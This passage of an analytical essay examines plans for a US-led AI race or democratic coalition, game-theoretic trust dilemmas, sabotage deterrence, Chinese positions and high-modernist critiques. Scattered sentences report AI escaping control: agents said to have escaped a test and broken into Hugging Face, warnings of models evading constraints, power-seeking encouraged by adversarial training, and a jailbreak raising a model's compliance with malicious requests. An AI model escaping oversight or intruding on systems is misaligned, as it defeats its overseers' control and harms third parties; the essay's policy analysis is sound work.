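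But the reply does not answer most of his criticism of the coalition. Moving quickly does not help its members see what a laboratory is doing in a country that has refused to join. And they could give other countries a say without waiting for a universal body. O'Keefe's plan would involve recipients from the beginning, though it relies on the same small group of chip-producing countries as Amodei's.

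There is also a moral objection to making benefits conditional on cooperation. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of its examples is the obstetric forceps, which a family of London surgeons invented in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than a century to protect their business, while women and babies died in difficult births. By contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

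If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right, the coalition would be offering states, in return for joining, something it already owed their people. This matters most for essentials such as lifesaving drugs. Withholding them because a government refused to join would hurt its citizens, who may have had no say in the decision. The argument gives less support to sharing everything, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves want to restrict uses such as surveillance by authoritarian states. They also treat the right to benefit from the technology as separate from a right to help govern it, so a coalition that shared generously could respect the right to benefit and still face Ryan's criticism.

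Governments accepted part of this argument in 1948 when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes everyone's right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Latin American delegates championed the provision because they saw access to science as necessary for economic development.

### Middle powers and developing countries

Middle powers are countries with some economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more hopeful that middle powers could preserve some real choice by acting together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on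 AI?* (2026) finds that more of them see the need to cooperate and calls for Britain to help.

They might also benefit from the distrust between the two leaders. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technologically capable "swing states" could mediate between rival systems of rules and certify AI systems when the great powers cannot check each other's claims. This would put them in a better position than simply receiving benefits. They could also help with the verification problem Ryan describes, if both sides gave them enough access.

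Poorer countries have reason to be suspicious of benefit-sharing. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, find that earlier schemes rarely reduced imbalances of power. In global health, for example, developing countries have provided genetic resources for research but usually have not received the resulting products, including those for pandemics. Wiaterek and Snoeij think India might negotiate better terms, because it is the largest market open to the big technology companies and was OpenAI's second-largest market. India could demand the means to develop AI locally as well as access to finished models. Most developing countries have no comparable market and would have to bargain as a group.

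Two international civil-society coalitions want to go further. In July 2026 they called on a UN meeting on AI governance to deliver an approach to AI led by developing countries and based on human rights, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026).

American strategists have sometimes recommended the dependence that these critics fear. The think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. It also favoured building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop the two countries from overtaking the United States in computing power.

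Such offers can still be attractive. In January 2026, Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) presents this as a diplomatic success that decades of other efforts had failed to produce. But both are wealthy countries with close ties to Washington, so their decisions are weak evidence of what a poor country would accept.

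Countries that dislike the coalition's terms can turn to Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026, a UN scientific panel recommended open-weight models in general as one option. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel said countries could adapt such models at modest cost, using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. Xinhua is China's state news agency, and China has an interest in promoting this advice, but the panel's reasoning applies to open-weight models from any country.

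Price is part of the appeal of open models. In early 2025, moderate use of one leading American model cost about $18 a month, which Dennis and colleagues calculated was about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly, but an open model also lets a country choose where to run it and how to adapt it.

A downloaded model also largely avoids the commitment problem, because its developer cannot take the copy back. In the earlier illustration, suppose free models already gave the weak state 15 of the 20 points the coalition was offering. The offer would add only 5, and the state would accept only if it was certain the coalition would keep its promise.

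Relying on free Chinese models has limits. A Chinese lab could stop publishing new models, and a country would still need chips and electricity to run the ones it had. An open model also comes with no promise of military protection. But Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, reports that India and the Gulf states are also expanding their technology offers to developing countries. To compete with a free download, the coalition would have to offer something more, such as a large supply of computing power or a vote on the rules.

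## How rival states would respond

Aschenbrenner would make his offer to China only once the United States was clearly going to win. Until then, China would have to watch the American lead grow without doing anything drastic. Katzke and Futerman doubt that China would do this. They accept the two assumptions behind the race: that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. But they argue that anyone who believes both should not want to race.

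### An attack before the project is finished

A decisive advantage has to arrive quickly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent to the American project would have a strong reason to act while the deterrent still worked.

An all-out nuclear war would be as bad for a rival government as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman therefore think it would be more likely to consider a limited attack on the project's infrastructure, hoping that the United States would not escalate. They cite a war game about a race to powerful AI in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because the players were not risking real cities. They also argue that the language of the plans, such as Amodei's "eternal 1991", gives China and Russia reason to fear for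 their security.

The danger from rivals would be small if they had not noticed how important superintelligence was, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. It would also be small if the United States could hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

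If spies can copy the project's work, rivals keep up and the lead disappears. The locked-down site that Aschenbrenner wants would protect the lead, but it would also give rivals more reason to use force, because they could no longer keep up by spying.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure that a rival would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and many officials are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not stop the other side's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But governments have run such risks before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving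 itself. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The risk of attack therefore depends on whether governments believe superintelligence is coming. It is low while Beijing doubts this, and it rises as writers like Aschenbrenner persuade people of it.

### A greater chance of losing control

Katzke and Futerman argue that people are more likely to lose control of a superintelligence if it is decisive, though they take no position on how high the risk is. A system that could defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. The system would probably be decisive only if it improved too fast for anyone to catch up, which would leave its developers very little time to work out how to control it. Methods that worked on a weaker system might fail on this one, and a race would tempt both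 countries to move researchers from safety to making the system more capable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give an example in *Against racing to AGI*. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They also point out that much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities. Those tests are useful only if the developer can stop when the results are bad, and racing makes it very difficult for a country to stop.

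The usual reply is that researchers need powerful models to learn how to make them safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical work. But more capable models will not by themselves produce a political agreement that gives the loser of a race a reason not to start a war. A race also leaves less time for legislation and diplomacy.

### Why the race may be a trust dilemma

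Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of racing make it a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt) instead. Each country would prefer to hold back if the other did too, and would race only because it feared that the other was racing.

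The table below uses invented numbers to show the difference. It gives the payoffs to one country, and its rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the country thinks there is a probability p that its rival will hold back. Its expected payoffs are:

- holding back: 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p
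- racing: 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2p + 1, which means that p, the probability that the rival holds back, is at least 0.5. If the country thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2. At 40%, holding back is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8. Two countries with the same interests could therefore end up at peace or in a race, depending only on how much they trusted each other.

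If racing alone pays 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is always 1 more than holding back. Racing is then the better choice however much a state trusts its rival to hold back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

The dispute between supporters and critics of a race is largely about that number. Someone who expects a democratic victory to bring a lasting "eternal 1991" will put the payoff from winning alone above the payoff from mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman put it lower, because the winner might have to survive an attack, keep control of the system and prevent a coup at home. (Their own payoff table seems to have two entries swapped, since it gives the better result to the country that gets left behind.)

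They also argue that inspections would not have to be perfect, because the better mutual restraint is than mutual racing, the less confident a country needs to be that its rival will hold back. In the illustration, if mutual restraint were worth 7 instead of 4, holding back would make sense once the chance that the rival would do the same passed 20%. But the threshold also depends on the other payoffs. If the payoff for racing alone rose from 3 to 6 at the same time, the threshold would return to 50%.

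In another of their examples, distrust leads a government to take a risk it would otherwise avoid. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. An inspection system that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision without making the technology any safer.

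Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its word may also learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman consider this a serious obstacle to controlling AI in general, since armies and businesses use much the same systems. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that are easy to observe, and countries could keep these separate from the computers their armed forces use.

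This is the least convincing step in their argument. The companies with the largest data centres use them to train general-purpose models for sale to the public, and an inspector might struggle to tell when work on an ordinary product had become an attempt at superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make large data centres a poor target for monitoring.

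### How much the numbers have to change

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and adjust the payoffs one at a time. The table shows each step. The last column is calculated from their numbers, which they meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Left behind | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
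| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Racing always pays more |
| Count the catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Racing always pays more |
| Doubt the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

Making a mutual race more dangerous is not enough to change either country's choice, because each still prefers to race if the other holds back and still fears being left behind if the other races.

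The reward for racing alone is lower in the third row because a country might win the race without gaining a decisive advantage. Very advanced AI could probably overwhelm a country that had only today's models, but perhaps not one whose models were slightly behind, and rivals can stay close by stealing or distilling the leader's models. Rapid self-improvement could widen the gap, but it would also make it more likely that nobody could control the AI.

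The final step assumes more than the others. Some of the extra payoff comes from joint safety research and agreed inspections, which do not automatically follow when two countries hold back. Without that extra payoff, a country would have to be certain of its rival's restraint before holding back itself.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to follow. They also think no country knows that its rival will race whatever happens, and they do not say what a country that did know this should do.

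Researchers at RAND modelled the same choice and found that a prisoner's dilemma could arise between the United States and China, but that the two could cooperate if both decided the risks of going faster outweighed the benefits of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also found that conditions for cooperation could appear when the model included risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals. Game theory can show that cooperation depends on these risks, but not how large they are.

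### Tegmark's suicide race

In *The Hopium Wars*, his 2024 essay against Amodei's entente, Tegmark argues that the race to AGI is a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one builds AGI, rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. His reason is that developers will probably be able to build AGI before they can control it. He considers China virtually certain to respond in kind if the West pursues the entente, and he expects both to cut corners.

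In the illustration, this means that racing alone, racing together and being left behind are all worth 0. Holding back is worth 4p, so it is better than racing as long as there is any chance that the rival will hold back too. Tegmark's argument therefore doesn't require China to be trustworthy, provided he is right that no winner could control what it had built. A reader who thinks the first country to finish would probably keep control will still see a reason to race.

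He would replace the entente with a rapid expansion of "tool AI", which people can control and which helps them with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own companies, as it does for medicines and aircraft. AGI developers would have to show that the chance of losing control was extremely low. He mentions that regulators want to keep the risk of a nuclear reactor meltdown below one in a million per year. Once the United States and China had both adopted such standards, they would share an interest in pressing other countries to do the same.

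This plan is attractive because each country would be acting in its own interest, just as Americans test new drugs for their own benefit rather than China's. But governments already hesitate to regulate AI because they fear falling behind, and Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration as an example. It is also hard to tell in advance which systems are tools. OpenAI presumably thought it had its agents under control until they escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

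### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A 2025 proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, relies on deterrence rather than trust. The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a state would refrain from building superintelligence because it expected its rivals to disrupt the attempt. Those rivals might begin with covert sabotage and would use military force only as a last resort.

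A believable threat would lower the payoff from racing alone, which is what distinguishes the two games. It could also give both countries more time to work on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a threat might be worth trying if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed imminent, but they reach no firm conclusion.

Deterrence works only if all the governments involved expect a response and roughly agree on what would provoke one. AI abilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles and change every few months, so a government might attack because it wrongly believed that a rival was close to superintelligence.

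Better security could also make the standoff more dangerous, because if projects became very hard to sabotage, rivals could stop them only by open military attack. The standoff would probably be temporary, since better algorithms and chips would eventually make large, visible data centres unnecessary. Meanwhile, governments might train their AI to work against their rivals, which could encourage the power-seeking behaviour that safety researchers are trying to prevent.

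IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that Russia may have more reason than China to carry out such attacks, because Russia has no other way to compete in AI. A deal between the US and China would not remove that danger.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient. They agree with the critics that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would endanger the United States. Their strategy is meant to deter conflict over AI without interrupting American progress. A rival has less to gain by attacking a system that can recover. Resilience also does not depend on the United States correctly judging how close China is to superintelligence.

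### The case for a long lead

Anthropic thinks the most dangerous situation is a close race. It argues that if Chinese labs were level with American ones or only slightly behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models quickly and skip safety measures, and governments would be reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. An American lead of one or two years would relieve that pressure and give the United States leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese AI experts now, but thinks such talks are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead.

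It also argues that who leads matters, because Chinese labs have been less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A US government centre found that when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

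These figures support the claim that American labs had better safeguards against misuse, but they are much weaker evidence about whether either country could control a superintelligence. Labs can also improve their safeguards without falling behind their competitors.

Anthropic's point about pressure is persuasive, and critics of racing make it too, though they disagree about how to relieve that pressure. Rendall and colleagues question Aschenbrenner's version of the argument, in which the United States would use part of a "healthy lead" to work on safety and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. They say this assumes that China would not attack first, that Washington could then intimidate Beijing or disarm it without unacceptable losses, and that Washington would make safety a priority. On the last point, they think the Trump administration has shown little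 concern for whether superintelligence would share human goals. The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September is some evidence of concern, though its commitments are voluntary.

The early Cold War gives little support to the view that a lead brings agreement. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 and caught up. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. Anthropic could reply that China cannot catch up as the Soviet Union did if it lacks the chips. But Katzke and Futerman expect a country that can neither catch up nor accept defeat to consider an attack. A long lead makes continuing the race less attractive to the country behind, which could then negotiate or use force.

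*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes a different defence of speed, though its contributors do not all agree. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable. She has good reason to worry about ambiguity, since wars can begin because both sides expect to win, and Rendall and colleagues accept that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

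Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that unbridled competition invites disaster. Faster development would probably make everyone safer if it showed sooner that AGI would leave the great powers roughly balanced. If it showed instead that one of them was about to dominate the rest, the shorter period of uncertainty would probably end in a more dangerous crisis.

### Whether AI would defeat nuclear deterrence

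In his contribution to the volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers will all remain vulnerable to each other after AGI, contrary to what Aschenbrenner and his critics assume. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks states could protect their arsenals with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence, but the forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that an attacker would have to both find an enemy's weapons and destroy all of them at almost the same moment, before anyone could order retaliation. The defender can also cheaply add decoys and camouflage. The Institute for Law & AI says Aschenbrenner could be right but thinks nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant.

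Sam Winter-Levy argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence is a key check on technologically powerful states. As long as it holds, he said, even a very large advantage in AI would not necessarily let one country completely dominate another, because each would still have to moderate its behaviour for fear of nuclear retaliation.

If Fearon is right, China has much less reason to attack an American project, which weakens Katzke and Futerman's case against racing. But China also has much less reason to accept American terms, and Aschenbrenner's endgame depends on China having no alternative. Anthropic's plan would be less affected, because Anthropic never promised that it would overcome a nuclear deterrent.

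Rendall and colleagues are not reassured, because they think it is very hard to predict what a superintelligence could do. They compare trying to do so to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that is, by hypothesis, beyond our understanding. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Governments might also act too quickly in a crisis if they feared, even wrongly, that they would lose their deterrent. A secure nuclear arsenal would also not protect anyone from an AI system that had escaped human control.

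### What China is doing and saying

Much of this argument depends on p, the probability that China would hold back if the United States did. The public evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI, but not that its government is racing to superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues see none of the secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China does not obviously talk or behave as though it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a similar argument about both countries. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and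 many labs published their weights. (The papers are not fully independent, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum helped to write both.)

This is fairly good evidence that China had no AI project resembling the Manhattan Project. It does not rule out a secret programme, although the data centres would be hard to hide. It also does not show what China would do if the United States began a project of its own.

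Anthropic reads Chinese intentions differently. It calls China the only country besides the United States with well-resourced labs pursuing frontier AI, and says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Some Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. The Chinese armed forces are buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. These actions show that China wants advanced AI and expects it to matter in war. But a country could do all of this without trying to be the first to build superintelligence, and Anthropic itself says the Chinese government puts a high priority on spreading AI through its economy.

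Chinese scholars have also responded to the idea of a democratic coalition. Four days after Amodei published his June essay, Yao Xu and Guo Borui examined it in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They read it as commercial and political strategy as well as policy. They argue that mandatory testing would add little burden for Anthropic, which already does such tests, but would burden smaller companies, universities and open-source developers. They think Amodei's support for export controls and a coalition of democracies was partly an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration.

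They also criticise Amodei's ban on autonomous weapons because it would apply only at home. They say a plan truly aimed at long-term human safety would apply the limit everywhere. Amodei intends the exception for defence against invaders, but a Chinese reader could easily conclude that it was meant for use against China.

The article gives the view of two scholars, not Chinese policy, and does not call for China to race. It shows how a coalition can damage the trust that a safety agreement would need. When the same essay combines proposals for safety rules and for controls on China's chip supply, Chinese readers have reason to suspect that the safety rules are meant to serve the chip controls.

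Official Chinese warnings about AI became stronger in November 2026, when an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A government that believes this should see less value in winning the race alone, as a trust dilemma requires. But it can still race despite fearing a loss of control, as several American AI companies do.

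China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. This looks something like the first stage of Tegmark's alternative, in which each country regulates its own companies for its own reasons. Both measures are still only planned, and their effect on a race would depend on whether the standards could stop a Chinese lab from training a dangerous model.

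The two governments have discussed AI directly, but only on a few subjects. Officials first met formally to discuss its risks in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement shows that rivals can cooperate on a specific danger while competing in other areas. It did not commit either country to limit the AI it builds, and inspectors would find it hard to verify compliance. Neither country signed the Paris Call of November 2026.

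Some cooperation would not need a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments share methods for controlling AI in the same way, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They also suggest bringing more Chinese experts into existing meetings on AI safety. The United States could do both while keeping its export controls, though it would have to make sure the methods it shared did not also help China build more capable models.

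## Whether the plans are high-modernist

Scott died in July 2024, a few weeks after Aschenbrenner published his essay, and never wrote about plans for superintelligence. Other writers have applied his ideas to AI in general. Horning, in *The slovenly wilderness*, thinks *Seeing Like a State* is relevant to debates about AI, but suspects that the industry exists to keep capitalism going rather than to improve anyone's life. He doesn't assess the national project or the coalition. The ratings in this table are therefore a new application of Scott's four conditions, and readers may reasonably dispute them.

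| Scott's condition | National project | Democratic coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative ordering | Present in the AI industry, mostly absent elsewhere | Partly present, in tracking chips and grading countries |
| High-modernist ideology | Partly present: sure where AI is heading, unsure of the planners | Partly present: modest about regulation, ambitious about world order |
| Authoritarian state | Absent at first, but the project could supply the tools for one | Absent at first, but depends on the strongest member |
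| Civil society too weak to resist | Present on the secure site, absent outside it | Absent, though outsiders could not easily challenge classified work |

Scott thought a full disaster needed all four conditions, and neither plan meets all four today. A national project would put separate labs under one command and sort researchers by security clearance. This would reorganize one industry, which is a narrower change than moving 5 million farmers into villages. The coalition would sort countries by checking how each government used AI and where its chips went.

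Those ratings could change once a plan was under way. If AI took over the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would depend on fewer people who could refuse an order. In Scott's cases, the authoritarian state existed before the planners began, but a national project could create the means of repression before there was an authoritarian state, under a government that did not intend to use them.

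### What the plans share with high modernism

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner describes San Francisco's AI researchers as among the few people who understand what they are building. He thinks licensing, safety standards and public computing for academics are based on a "category error" because they treat superintelligence as an ordinary technology. He calls most other political argument about AI "a sideshow". These views are close to what Scott described as the high-modernist belief that political interests can only obstruct specialists' solutions.

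Scott also wrote that Rathenau, who organized Germany's war economy, thought decisions about the economy followed from technical and economic necessity rather than ideology. Aschenbrenner similarly says the country will need the government to take charge of superintelligence whichever administration is in office. When experts present a plan as a necessity, it is hard for people to vote against it.

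A small group can still be right, as Leo Szilard was when he saw that an atomic bomb was possible before most physicists did. Two readers argued about this in the comments on *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One thought Aschenbrenner was trying to make his story come true by talking of an inner circle and an inevitable outcome. The other replied that these were empirical claims, and that anyone who thought them false should explain why. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but it does not answer Scott's complaint that experts used their knowledge to rule out everyone else's judgement.

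Certainty about the future also matters because, as Scott noted, people discount a future benefit less when they feel sure of getting it. Suppose a plan promises a benefit worth 100. A planner who is 90% sure of success would accept sacrifices worth up to 90 for it, while one who is 20% sure would accept only up to 20. A planner who overestimates the odds will therefore ask people to sacrifice too much now.

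*The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, examines how such certainty narrows policy. It compares texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development, and the DAIR institute, which focuses on present harms. Each presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its remedy. The study does not cover Aschenbrenner or Amodei, or trace how these stories reach officials. Aschenbrenner fits the pattern well, since he calls the project inevitable and leaves open only when it will start and how good it will be. Amodei fits it less well, because he allows that some countries may never join the coalition and that its rules may have to change.

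Both plans also depend on a few simple categories, such as democracies and autocracies, or leaders and laggards, which leave out a good deal. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are useful partners in the chip supply chain but not democracies, and an elected American government blacklisted Anthropic. Scott also argued that a state can force the world to fit its categories. A coalition that denies a country chips because it is behind will keep it behind. If Washington treats China as though it were racing to superintelligence, Chinese officials may decide that they need to race.

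*How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, from Henry Farrell's newsletter, argues that speculation about AGI helped inspire DOGE, Elon Musk's 2025 drive to cut the American civil service. It criticizes people who think this way for a related simplification, picturing bureaucracy as coordination from the top, where the main problem is that lower levels fail to carry out orders. Aschenbrenner's demand for a "sane chain of command" is open to the same criticism, because it does little to address what the people at the top would need to learn from those below.

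The public would also have to wait for an open civilian market until somebody decided the danger had passed. This is the most high-modernist feature of Aschenbrenner's plan. Amodei's plan is less high-modernist in this respect, because he wants Congress to pass laws and treats public worry about AI as a reason to act.

### How a security threat can do the work of an ideology

Scott's planners usually asked people to believe in a perfect society. Neither plan does this, but a threat to national survival can have a similar effect. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explain how in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main statement of securitization theory. Someone with authority declares a threat to the existence of something people value, usually the state. If the relevant audience agrees, measures that normal politics would forbid become acceptable; otherwise, the attempt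 fails.

*Against Aschenbrenner* illustrates the theory with two imaginary countries. One builds a coal plant near the border, and the pollution kills ten of its neighbour's citizens every year. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. But if the first country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a real possibility. The expected responses differ because people have learned to see missiles, but not pollution, as a matter of security, even though the pollution kills more people.

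For a national project, writers such as Aschenbrenner can make the argument, but only someone like the president or the defence secretary has the authority to declare the emergency. Congress would then have to accept it and provide the money. Judges would have to accept it too, or at least defer to the officials who declared it, and the labs would have to go along with a merger. Public acceptance matters because voters could replace the politicians involved.

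Several measures that Americans normally resist would then become acceptable: vast secret spending, state direction of private companies, a ban on publishing research, and limits on whether scientists may leave. A coalition's measures would mostly be controls on trade and on access to models, along with shared intelligence and classified computing power.

Security can take the place of ideology in Scott's account. High modernism gave planners a reason to act and a reason to dismiss people who objected. A security threat also gives officials a reason to act, and it lets them say that objections must wait until the country is safe. Sacrifices for the country's survival are also harder to refuse than the sacrifices high modernists asked for in return for a better future.

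*Against Aschenbrenner* counts 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity". Of the essay's seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to everyone. These counts suggest that Aschenbrenner puts America's survival ahead of humanity's, though word counts are a crude measure and he also wrote at length about keeping superintelligence under control.

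The post relies on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers responded to possible threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons and climate change. He found that they tended to fail when each government defined the problem as a threat to its own nation. They did better on the ozone hole, and to some extent on biological weapons, where the idea of a shared threat gained more acceptance. If this holds for AI, it supports Forethought's worry that a government that set out to beat China would struggle to use its lead for a pause.

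A threat described as "constructed" can still be real. An AI that can break into critical systems is dangerous, and a government cannot use the theory to work out how dangerous. Aschenbrenner's critics also consider extraordinary measures. *Against Aschenbrenner* favours treating superintelligence as a threat to humanity, which might justify a worldwide moratorium. To enforce one, governments would have to track chips and inspect data centres across the world, which is administrative ordering on a larger scale than either plan proposes.

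Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* uses the word more loosely, for any shift of decisions about AI from civilian to national security circles. In early 2025, Leicht thought this shift was much less certain than people in AI assumed. President Trump, for example, had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build data centres for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms.

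Leicht suspected that some people were predicting the shift because they would gain from it. Leading labs could use their ties to the government to keep out new competitors, and defence start-ups could win long contracts. Safety advocates might find that Republicans who disliked regulating a commercial product would accept controls on a strategic one. Others then adopted the language of security to keep up with the apparent trend, which strengthened it. The predictions may still be right, but these motives are a reason to check them against what governments do.

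By December 2026 the attempt had only partly succeeded in the United States. Courts had split over the Pentagon's use of national security powers against Anthropic, Congress had not funded a national AGI project, and most Americans wanted slower AI development.

### What happens to the three liberal barriers

Scott thought that a private sphere, a private economy and representative institutions restrained high modernism in liberal democracies. A security emergency would weaken some of these restraints more than others.

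The private sphere is the barrier that the plans would weaken least, at first. The constant monitoring Aschenbrenner proposes would apply to a few hundred core researchers, who would know about it when they joined. The larger risk is that a government would use the AI it had built to monitor everyone else. If the United States adopted Amodei's proposed ban on buying personal data in bulk, the private sphere would be better protected.

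The private economy would lose more. Aschenbrenner expects the head of the project to put the economy on a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions of AI chips. Liberals object that officials cannot run an economy in detail. He could reply that his project would buy from companies, as Groves did, and leave them to work out how to fill the orders. This defence is reasonable for the first few years, but it becomes weaker if the government has to decide which hospitals, banks and laboratories get computing power while the project takes most of it. The coalition would restrict who could buy chips but mostly leave companies to run themselves.

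Representative institutions, which Scott considered the most important barrier, are also the most vulnerable. His comparison with famine, taken from Sen, works only if people can see the harm, and voters could not see a failed safety test in a classified data centre as they can see an empty shop. Leicht adds that officials could dismiss outside experts for not knowing what the secret systems could do. Elections would continue, but voters would know too little to judge the project.

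The history of the atomic bomb suggests that secrecy can temporarily remove this barrier. Congress knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project during the war, but in 1946 it put atomic energy under a civilian commission. It could do this because the bomb was no longer secret and the government still depended on Congress for money. A government with a decisive advantage at home might not depend on its legislature for money.

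### The case against the charge

The disasters Scott describes happened under Stalin, Mao and one-party states, while the governments in these plans hold elections and have independent courts. The newsletter The Roots of Progress argues that he gave this difference too little weight. It compares his four conditions to a list of the causes of the worst wildfires that includes dry brush, drought, strong winds and "a committed arsonist". The arsonist corresponds to the authoritarian state, and without one the other items are ordinary conditions that people usually survive.

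Scott would accept part of this, but he also wrote that a planner's democratic convictions were separate from high modernism and often conflicted with it. That Aschenbrenner and Amodei believe in democracy does not settle whether their plans are high-modernist. It is a better reason to expect that someone could stop the plans if they went wrong.

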